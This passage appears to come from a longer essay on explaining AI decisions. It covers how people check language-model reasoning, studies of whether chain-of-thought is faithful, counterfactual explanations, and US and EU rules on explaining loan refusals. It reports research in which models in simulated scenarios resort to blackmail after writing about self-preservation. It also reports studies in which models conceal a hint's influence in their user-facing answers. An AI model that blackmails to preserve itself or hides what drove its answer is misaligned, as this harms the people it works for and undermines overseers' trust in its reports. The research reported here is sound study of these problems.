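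What-if testing also works differently with a language model. The user can edit the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and run the model again. They can also keep the prompt, replace one of the model's written steps and have the model continue from there. A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, but any word in a prompt could affect the result, including words that have nothing to do with the loan.

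Chance also affects the output, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and argues that a single run is not definitive evidence. If a user raises the income and the refusal becomes an approval, the edit may not have caused the change.

### Finding the mistake in a maths solution

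Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested stepping most directly, in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They recruited 129 students at two US universities and excluded four whose average times were suspiciously short or long, leaving 125. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The solutions were to grade-school maths problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, point to the wrong step.

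| Format | What the reader sees | Correct judgements | Wrong step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | All the steps as paragraphs | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | One step at a time, with buttons | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Stepped code | Lines of simplified code, with playback buttons | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | Linked boxes for the values, with playback buttons | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

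All three interactive formats significantly beat plain text on both accuracy measures. They did not differ significantly in accuracy from one another, so the graph's lead could be due to chance. No pair of formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for correct judgements, wrong steps found and time. Three different measures are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats, and the main finding depends on those.

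A more serious problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The interactive formats might therefore have helped partly by making people more suspicious. The results for finding the wrong step suggest that suspicion wasn't the only reason, because the solutions had four to seven steps and guessing would find the wrong one at most a quarter of the time. But each student saw only one correct solution, so each format's false-alarm rate depends on about 31 judgements. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced set of 18 solutions would have tired people out.

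The study also doesn't isolate the effect of stepping. Unlike the plain text, all three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each variable its own colour. According to the paper, the code format did not follow the rule of showing one step at a time, yet its readers did about as well as those with stepped text. The layout and colours may therefore explain much of the benefit. Testing a version with the colours and summary but no stepping would show how much stepping itself adds.

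Zhou and colleagues planted nine types of error, such as miscalculations, missing steps and wrong units, and found no significant difference between the formats on any single type. They take this as a sign that the benefit extends across error types, but with about 31 judgements per type in each format, the study could easily have missed differences.

The students could also redo the sums, which makes these solutions the kind of checkable explanation that Fok and Weld favour. A loan reviewer could use a similar display to notice that a language model had added up the applicant's income wrongly, but it would help much less in judging whether the applicant will repay.

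Organising the reasoning differently can also backfire. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways for a model to write its reasoning, including a simple sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers used GPT-5 to generate the texts and planted a single error in some of them. The 50 participants preferred the plans and smaller problems, but the simple sequence gave more support for finding errors. The preferred formats also led participants to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and to trust the reasoning highly with little willingness to check it.

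These results can be reconciled with those of Zhou and colleagues, who changed only how the screen displayed the reasoning. In this study the text itself changed, and a plan gives people more to read and possibly doubt. People liked the more structured versions in both studies, but those versions helped them find mistakes only in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

### Diagrams for longer reasoning

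Current models can write reasoning with more than a hundred steps, too many to click through one by one. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for reasoning this long. It first splits the reasoning into sentences. A language model then picks out the sentences that make a checkable claim and links each one to the earlier sentences it relies on. ReasonDiag checks factual claims through a web search. To check the logic, it translates sentences into formulas and runs them through a solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

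Suppose someone asks a model how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model writes that the launch was in 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The launch was in 1990, so the web search should flag the first step. The subtraction follows from the wrong date, so it can pass the logic check, but ReasonDiag outlines it in red to show that it depends on an error.

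The display is a form of progressive disclosure. An overview shows the reasoning as a row of dots, with red arcs from suspected errors to the later steps they affect. Section summaries and the original text appear below the overview, and clicking a flagged step brings up the evidence against it. One participant, a maths student, used the display to check a 97-step calculation. She clicked on the final answer, saw the red outline and followed the links back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

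ReasonDiag raises a lot of false alarms. The researchers tested it on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, given a simple prompt to judge whether each sentence was wrong, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At these rates, in a text with 100 checkable sentences and 10 errors, ReasonDiag would catch 8 errors and wrongly flag about 18 sentences, while GPT-5 would catch 6 or 7 and wrongly flag about 9.

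The researchers accept more false alarms in order to catch more errors, because a missed error could leave the reader searching the whole text. This is reasonable if readers check the flags instead of trusting them. About 44% of the false alarms came from misjudging a few early steps and then flagging later steps that relied on them, so a reader who clears an early step can often clear several later ones too.

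Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two faulty texts and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. The paper concludes that the tool works better than reading plain text. But nobody used plain text for comparison, and the paper doesn't report how many errors participants found, so the ratings show only that people found the tool helpful.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets people inspect and change a model's reasoning. Hippo turns the reasoning into a tree of topics, and users can add, edit or delete branches before the model writes its answer. It also pauses to prompt users for details the model has had to assume, such as their budget for a trip.

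Sixteen people used both Hippo and a version with editable plain text to get advice on personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when parents with cognitive decline can't manage their money. On seven-point scales, Hippo raised their sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75, their awareness of the model's assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25, and their confidence in their decision from 5.06 to 6.06. Their satisfaction with the answer and their caution in reading it did not change significantly. Seven people said they became more cautious and seven said they became less so.

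The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. Several people liked how personal the answers felt. That is good when they want advice, but risky when they are checking the model's reasoning, because someone who deletes a consideration they dislike will probably get an answer closer to their own view and could mistake that for confirmation.

People also rarely edited the tree unless Hippo prompted them with a question. One participant said of the plain-text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Nobody collapsed any branches while the tree was growing, and only three people did afterwards. One suggested starting with the main topics and letting users expand them, which is closer to ordinary progressive disclosure.

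### Which step made the difference?

A program can identify which reasoning steps deserve a closer look. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures a sentence's influence by comparing the model's final answers with and without it. The model continues its reasoning 100 times from the text before the sentence, and 100 times from the same text with the sentence included.

Often the model simply writes the same idea again in other words, which says little about what would happen without it. The researchers therefore discard runs in which the replacement is too similar to the original sentence. They score the remaining difference as

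influence = the sum, over every final answer, of p(without) × ln(p(without) ÷ p(with))

Here p(with) and p(without) are the shares of runs that reach a given answer with and without the sentence. A score of zero means the sentence makes no difference.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 62 of 100 runs without it. In 60 of the runs without the sentence, the model restates the same idea, and 54 of those runs are right. In the other 40, it takes a different approach, and only 8 are right. The influence is 0.28 if all 100 runs without the sentence count, but 1.36 if the 60 restatements are discarded.

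In one real example, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s takes four. The model first reasons that all five take four, which would give 20. The chance of a correct final answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 of its reasoning, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430 and eventually leads the model to 19. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

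Across 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that did calculations. Someone who checks only the arithmetic could therefore overlook the choice of approach that decided the answer. But influence doesn't measure correctness, since a sentence that introduces an error can score as highly as one that corrects it. The method is also too laborious to do by hand. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a solution of average length, with 100 continuations each, would take about 14,400 runs.

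Editing a step by hand is much quicker, but less reliable. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with choosing among continuations the model had written itself. A model may also repeat a deleted step later. So if a Hippo user deletes a step and the answer stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the step didn't matter.

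The same researchers used their method to test the reasons that models give for their actions. In simulated scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, a model may first write about preserving itself. These sentences had little effect on whether the blackmail happened, although a reader would naturally have taken them for the motive.

### Edits that shouldn't change the answer

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a simpler test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates it with a program that looks for odd behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain animation code that included a function that takes two numbers, labelled "max" and "min", and returns a random whole number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds the second input to a random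 number from 0 to 9. The model's explanation often gave the range incorrectly as 2 to 9.

The program changed the labels to "a" and "b", which has no effect on what the code does. The model then made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30, so the original labels had evidently misled it. Running each prompt many times matters because the model avoided the mistake in 4 of the 30 responses to the original prompt, so a single rerun without any edit would have had about a 13% chance of avoiding it too.

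This kind of edit can reveal an error, unlike a change to an applicant's income. Changing the labels can't change the correct description of the code, so if the descriptions contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A loan reviewer could reorder the paragraphs in an applicant's file, or change the applicant's name, and run the model several times on each version. If the recommendation consistently differs between versions, something irrelevant is affecting it. The test can't show whether a recommendation is right, even if it's the same every time.

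### Sound steps and hidden reasons

The students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could verify an answer by checking its steps, whether or not those steps reflected how the model reached it. But checking the steps can't show why the model gave that answer. For example, every sentence in an explanation about a loan applicant could be true and relevant while the recommendation depended on something missing from the explanation.

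*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, 2026) tested how often correct answers come with valid reasoning, using artificial maths problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic but got the relationships between quantities wrong, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake.

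Puduppully also scrambled the words in a tenth of the reasoning sentences used to train a model. That model answered almost as accurately as one trained on clean text, although none of its reasoning passed the checks. A reader who finds a bad step has good reason to doubt the argument, but the answer may still be right.

A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line naming a different option as the one a Stanford professor thinks is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

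The result can depend heavily on which text they check. Many models write a long "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and 0.0% of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which seems to draw on the same data, examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models. The thinking and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%. Users of some models will therefore rarely learn about the hint unless they open the thinking text, which usually mentions it.

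These percentages are less exact than they look. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to judge whether texts were faithful, which gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Mentioning the hint also doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, since a model may bring it up only when checking an answer it has already reached.

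There is also evidence that models' explanations carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ only in age. Other language models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, and had to predict its answer to the second. They did this with and without the tested model's explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

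gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations seem to help people as well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that they made participants more accurate and more confident in predicting a model's answers to altered questions.

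Whether models have any special insight into themselves is less clear. In the study of 18 models, a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

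Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in the 18-model study were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation looks sound by itself, and only the edited case shows that the stated principle didn't decide the answer.

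### How much of the reasoning products show

Users can inspect a model's reasoning only if its provider displays it. Chen and colleagues, who built ReasonDiag, listed what seven providers displayed as of March 2026.

| Provider and example model | In the app | To developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Summary | Full text |
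| xAI, Grok 3 and 4 | Summary | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Full text | Full text |
| Qwen, Qwen3 and 3.5 | Full text | Full text |
| Mistral, Magistral | Full text | Full text |

Companies can change these displays, so the list may not match their current products. A "summary" here is a reworded version of the model's reasoning that the company controls. It is quicker to read than a hundred steps, but it can leave out a mistake, just as the E-meter's gauge hid errors that the coloured words exposed. It could also leave out an admission that a hint influenced the answer. If the reader can't open a more detailed layer, they can't tell whether anything like this is missing. ReasonDiag can still check the steps in a summary, though in less detail.

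### Asking the model what would change its answer

A user can also ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation. The applicant might type, "What would have got me approved?" and get the reply, "An income of $50,000." Unlike DiCE, the language model can produce a plausible number without testing it.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked such statements by running the changed input in a new conversation. Seven models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features, few enough for the researchers to run every combination and find the smallest change that altered each prediction.

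When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models almost always suggested changes that worked, but that were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on house prices. But when it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little, and their average success rate on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Even then, they found the smallest working change only 15% of the time.

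The first kind of answer is like telling the refused applicant that an income of $1 million would have won approval, which is true but useless. The second is like telling them that $41,000 would have been enough, when that income gives a score of 8.2 under the simple loan rule and they would be refused again.

The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one of the models, and 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. More capable models weren't clearly better at the task.

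Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did find that larger models do better. They asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change their own classifications. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The tasks may explain the different results, since replacing "terrible" with "great" in a review is easier than finding the exact income at which a prediction changes. Both studies used models that are now old, so newer ones may do better.

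The way a user asks also affects the explanation. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and closer to what people considered important. However, these edits changed the models' own classifications less often, so the explanations were less accurate about the models' behaviour even though they looked better.

Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model can run it with a proposed change instead of asking it to predict the change's effect. Before sending an applicant a letter suggesting changes, a lender could run the model with each change several times, each time in a new conversation, and include only the changes that consistently lead to approval.

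## What-if answers for people who contest a decision

A refused loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model, edit a copy of their own file or adjust a counterfactual search, so they depend on what the lender sends them. The lender first sends a notice of the refusal, then an explanation, which the applicant may have to request. The applicant can then correct the record, ask for a review, or change something and apply again. The law sets minimum requirements for some of these steps, and these requirements differ between the United States and the European Union.

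### The American notice

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant they have 60 days to ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as a specific reason, so "Refused. You scored 8 and needed 10" would not be enough.

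The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The averages in this example are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
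|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 7 | None | 11 | 3 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The first method puts missed payments at the top and leaves out income, while the second puts income first. Either list would be lawful. Under the commentary, a lender can name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so the notice doesn't have to include a number or say what change, such as an income of $50,000, would have led to approval. A notice based on the first method can still be more useful than a counterfactual for finding a wrong entry, because it lists missed payments first, and a search for the smallest change may never report them.

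If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it, request a free copy and dispute errors. The agency must usually investigate a dispute within 30 days. That procedure covers only the agency's file, so if the lender's own clerk made the mistake, the applicant has to persuade the lender, and neither law obliges the lender to reopen the refusal.

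The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used to publish guidance on how these rules apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't accurately and specifically explain the refusal. According to NASCUS's *Circular 2023-03*, a summary from an association of credit-union supervisors, the duty to give reasons applied equally to "black box" models. A 2022 CFPB circular dealt with complex algorithms.

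The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* says the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". The withdrawals removed the CFPB's interpretation of the rules, but the rules remain, so lenders using AI still have to give specific reasons. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the agency still holds lenders to their disclosure duties whatever model they use, though the article may be describing the old circulars rather than a replacement.

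### The European explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved". A lender whose staff genuinely make the decision may fall outside these rules. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice treated the credit score itself as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

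The main ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

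The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. A staged explanation, with a short account first and more detail for those who want it, seems a natural way to meet this standard, though the judgment doesn't discuss one.

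The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to an official endorsement of counterfactual explanations, but the judgment only permits them. It doesn't require them, or oblige anyone to provide a tool in which people can try changes of their own. It also doesn't settle how many changes a lender must report. A lender could tell the refused applicant only that $10,000 more income would have been enough, which is true but leaves out the missed payment.

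The Court of Justice noted that Article 15 also gives people the right to see the data itself, so that they can check that it is correct. An applicant who suspects a mistake should therefore ask for the record as well as the explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a business secret was at stake. Less than two weeks later, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the judgment.

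The right of access has limits. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* reports a ruling that companies can refuse requests made only to obtain compensation. The ruling shouldn't affect someone trying to understand why they were refused a loan. The right could also change. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, the European Parliament was still considering a draft amendment to the GDPR in August 2026.

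### Article 86 and its awkward start date

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that uses an AI system, covering the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a lender can't avoid it just by having an employee approve each refusal.

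Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals or interactive tools, and it doesn't give people a right to a new decision. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which leaves its overlap with the GDPR uncertain. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, advises people to make claims under both laws together. It recommends that companies disclose the input data, how far each criterion influenced the result, and whether a human could correct it, free of charge and within a month. These requests are sensible but go further than the wording of Article 86.

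Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules on high-risk systems. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone still took effect in August, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex does not change Article 86. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk. For credit scoring, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

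Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A literal reading could exclude an unchanged credit model from Article 86 indefinitely. Soares (2026) warned of this kind of gap in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while the delay was still being negotiated. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.

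The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers request an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Górski argues that its wording is close enough to the GDPR's that one law can guide how the other is read, but notes that not everyone agrees.

### Correcting the record and asking for a review

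An applicant's next request should depend on what they think went wrong. If an entry is false, they can use their right under the GDPR to have it corrected, then ask the lender to rerun the decision with the corrected file. Only the reviewer needs a what-if tool for this.

The reviewer should use the version of the model that made the original decision. If the lender has since changed the model, running the corrected file through the new version would show whether the applicant qualifies today, but not whether the mistake caused the refusal. Keeping old versions lets the lender answer both questions. None of the provisions described here expressly requires a lender to rerun a file this way, though it would be a practical way to make the human review more meaningful.

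An applicant may accept that their record is accurate but think the lender is wrong to penalise a recent change of job. Testing different inputs can't settle that disagreement, so the applicant has to argue the point. GDPR Article 22 lets them argue it to a person, who may still disagree.

### Planning another application

Someone who wants to reapply can already experiment with a credit-score simulator. Capital One, myFICO and others offer them to American consumers. The user picks an event, such as paying down a credit card, opening a new account or missing a payment, and sees an estimate of the resulting score. The providers warn that the real score may differ.

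A simulator also doesn't reproduce the lender's decision, because the lender may use a different score and sets its own cut-off. American credit reports don't record income, so the refused applicant can't use a tool based on them to find out whether earning $50,000 would be enough. A simulator is useful for learning that a late payment does more damage than a new card, but much less useful for challenging a particular refusal.

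GAM Coach, an open-source research tool, comes closer to what the applicant needs. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) designed it for generalised additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each feature and add them up. The simple loan score is one such model, though in others a feature's contribution can follow a curve. Because the contributions are separate, the program can list possible changes to each feature, with the points each change would gain and its difficulty, then search for the easiest combination that reaches the cut-off.

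Users can tell GAM Coach how hard a feature is for them to change, set an acceptable range and limit the number of changes. Suppose the refused applicant rules out changing the missed payment and doesn't expect their income to rise above $45,000. That income gives a score of 9, so they would also need another year in the job, and the tool would suggest both changes together.

In a study with 41 participants, Wang and colleagues found that people considered the tool usable and useful, and preferred personalised plans to generic ones. Judging by activity logs, this kind of transparency may also give ordinary users more chances to notice counterintuitive patterns in a model. That could help someone contest a rule if they can show that the pattern is unjustified as well as surprising. The study didn't test whether people could carry out their plans, or whether a lender would approve those who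 did.

### When the advice goes out of date

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examine the gap between a plan and an approval in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They group counterfactuals with the reasons in American credit notices because both highlight a few features and leave out the rest. Both are useful only under certain assumptions, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.

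An applicant told to "earn $50,000" still has to choose how. They could ask for a raise, work overtime or change employers, and these have different effects on the rest of the file. In the earlier example, a new job at that salary would reset their years of service and lower their score to 7. The choice also affects things outside the model, such as whether the new hours leave time to care for a child. Many lenders also set an interest rate, so an applicant who reaches the cut-off might get a loan they can't afford.

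Another assumption is that the model will stay the same. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to $50,000 from their current employer within a few months, but the lender has meanwhile moved its cut-off from 10 to 11.

| Application | Score | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 10 | Refused |
| Income of $50,000, old cut-off | 10 | 10 | Approved |
| Income of $50,000, new cut-off | 10 | 11 | Refused |
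| Income of $50,000 and a fourth year in the job, new cut-off | 11 | 11 | Approved |
| Income of $55,000, new cut-off | 11 | 11 | Approved |

The applicant did what the letter described and was refused again. The letter accurately described what would have happened under the rule in force at the time, but most people would read "With an income of $50,000, you would have been approved" as advice about the future.

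The simplest remedy is to date the statement and say that the rule may change. This prevents a misunderstanding but leaves the applicant with all the risk. A safety margin, such as the $55,000 suggested earlier, would still have been enough after this change, but applicants who reapply before the rule changes would have to meet a higher figure than it requires.

A stronger response is to honour the advice for a fixed period. The lender might promise to approve anyone who reaches $50,000 within six months, as long as the rest of their file is no worse. Keeping this promise can lead to more defaults. Suppose the lender raised its cut-off because it now expects 8% of borrowers who score 10 to default, up from 5%. If 200 people return with that score and the lender approves them, it should expect 16 defaults instead of 10. The lender can limit these losses by shortening the period, and it can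 predict changes to its own rule better than applicants can.

The promise can't be unconditional. EU consumer credit law requires a lender to assess, before lending, whether the borrower can repay, so old advice can't guarantee a loan to someone who can no longer afford it. A lender may also discover that its old rule was discriminatory or faulty. In either case, it could still owe the applicant an explanation of what had changed, which would be far more useful than a second letter that doesn't mention the first.

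Someone contesting the original refusal needs to know what the old rule did with their data. A later change to the cut-off matters little to them, because it doesn't make that information out of date.

### Gaming and copying

Lenders have reasons to limit what they reveal. If applicants know that an income of $50,000 is enough, some may exaggerate theirs. But applicants can also raise their scores honestly. Someone who learns that missed payments lower their score and starts paying on time has become a better borrower, which is presumably what the lender wants. The risk of applicants gaming the score is greatest for inputs they can alter without changing their ability to repay, and lenders can reduce it by checking payslips.

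A competitor could use a what-if tool to copy the decision rule. If the tool displays the score, four runs are enough to recover the whole loan rule, one with the original file and three that each change one input. The competitor can calculate the three weights from the differences in score, then use the original score to confirm that the rule adds no constant. Even if the tool hides the score, a competitor who knows that the rule is a weighted sum can reproduce every decision from three well-chosen cases that fall exactly on the line between approval and refusal. A complicated model would take many more runs to copy, but each counterfactual reveals something about where its decisions change.

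Barocas and colleagues point out that this puts usefulness in tension with secrecy. They also describe a paradox about autonomy, in which the lender has to learn more about someone's life, or make assumptions about it, to give advice that suits it. A tool like GAM Coach could let applicants set their own limits and keep them on their computers. But running the search there means sending the model there too, and applicants could then copy it.

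Lenders can give different people different levels of access. An applicant could get a limited number of runs of the what-if tool, starting from their own file, while a regulator or court tests the full model in confidence. The applicant would need enough runs to test combinations of changes.
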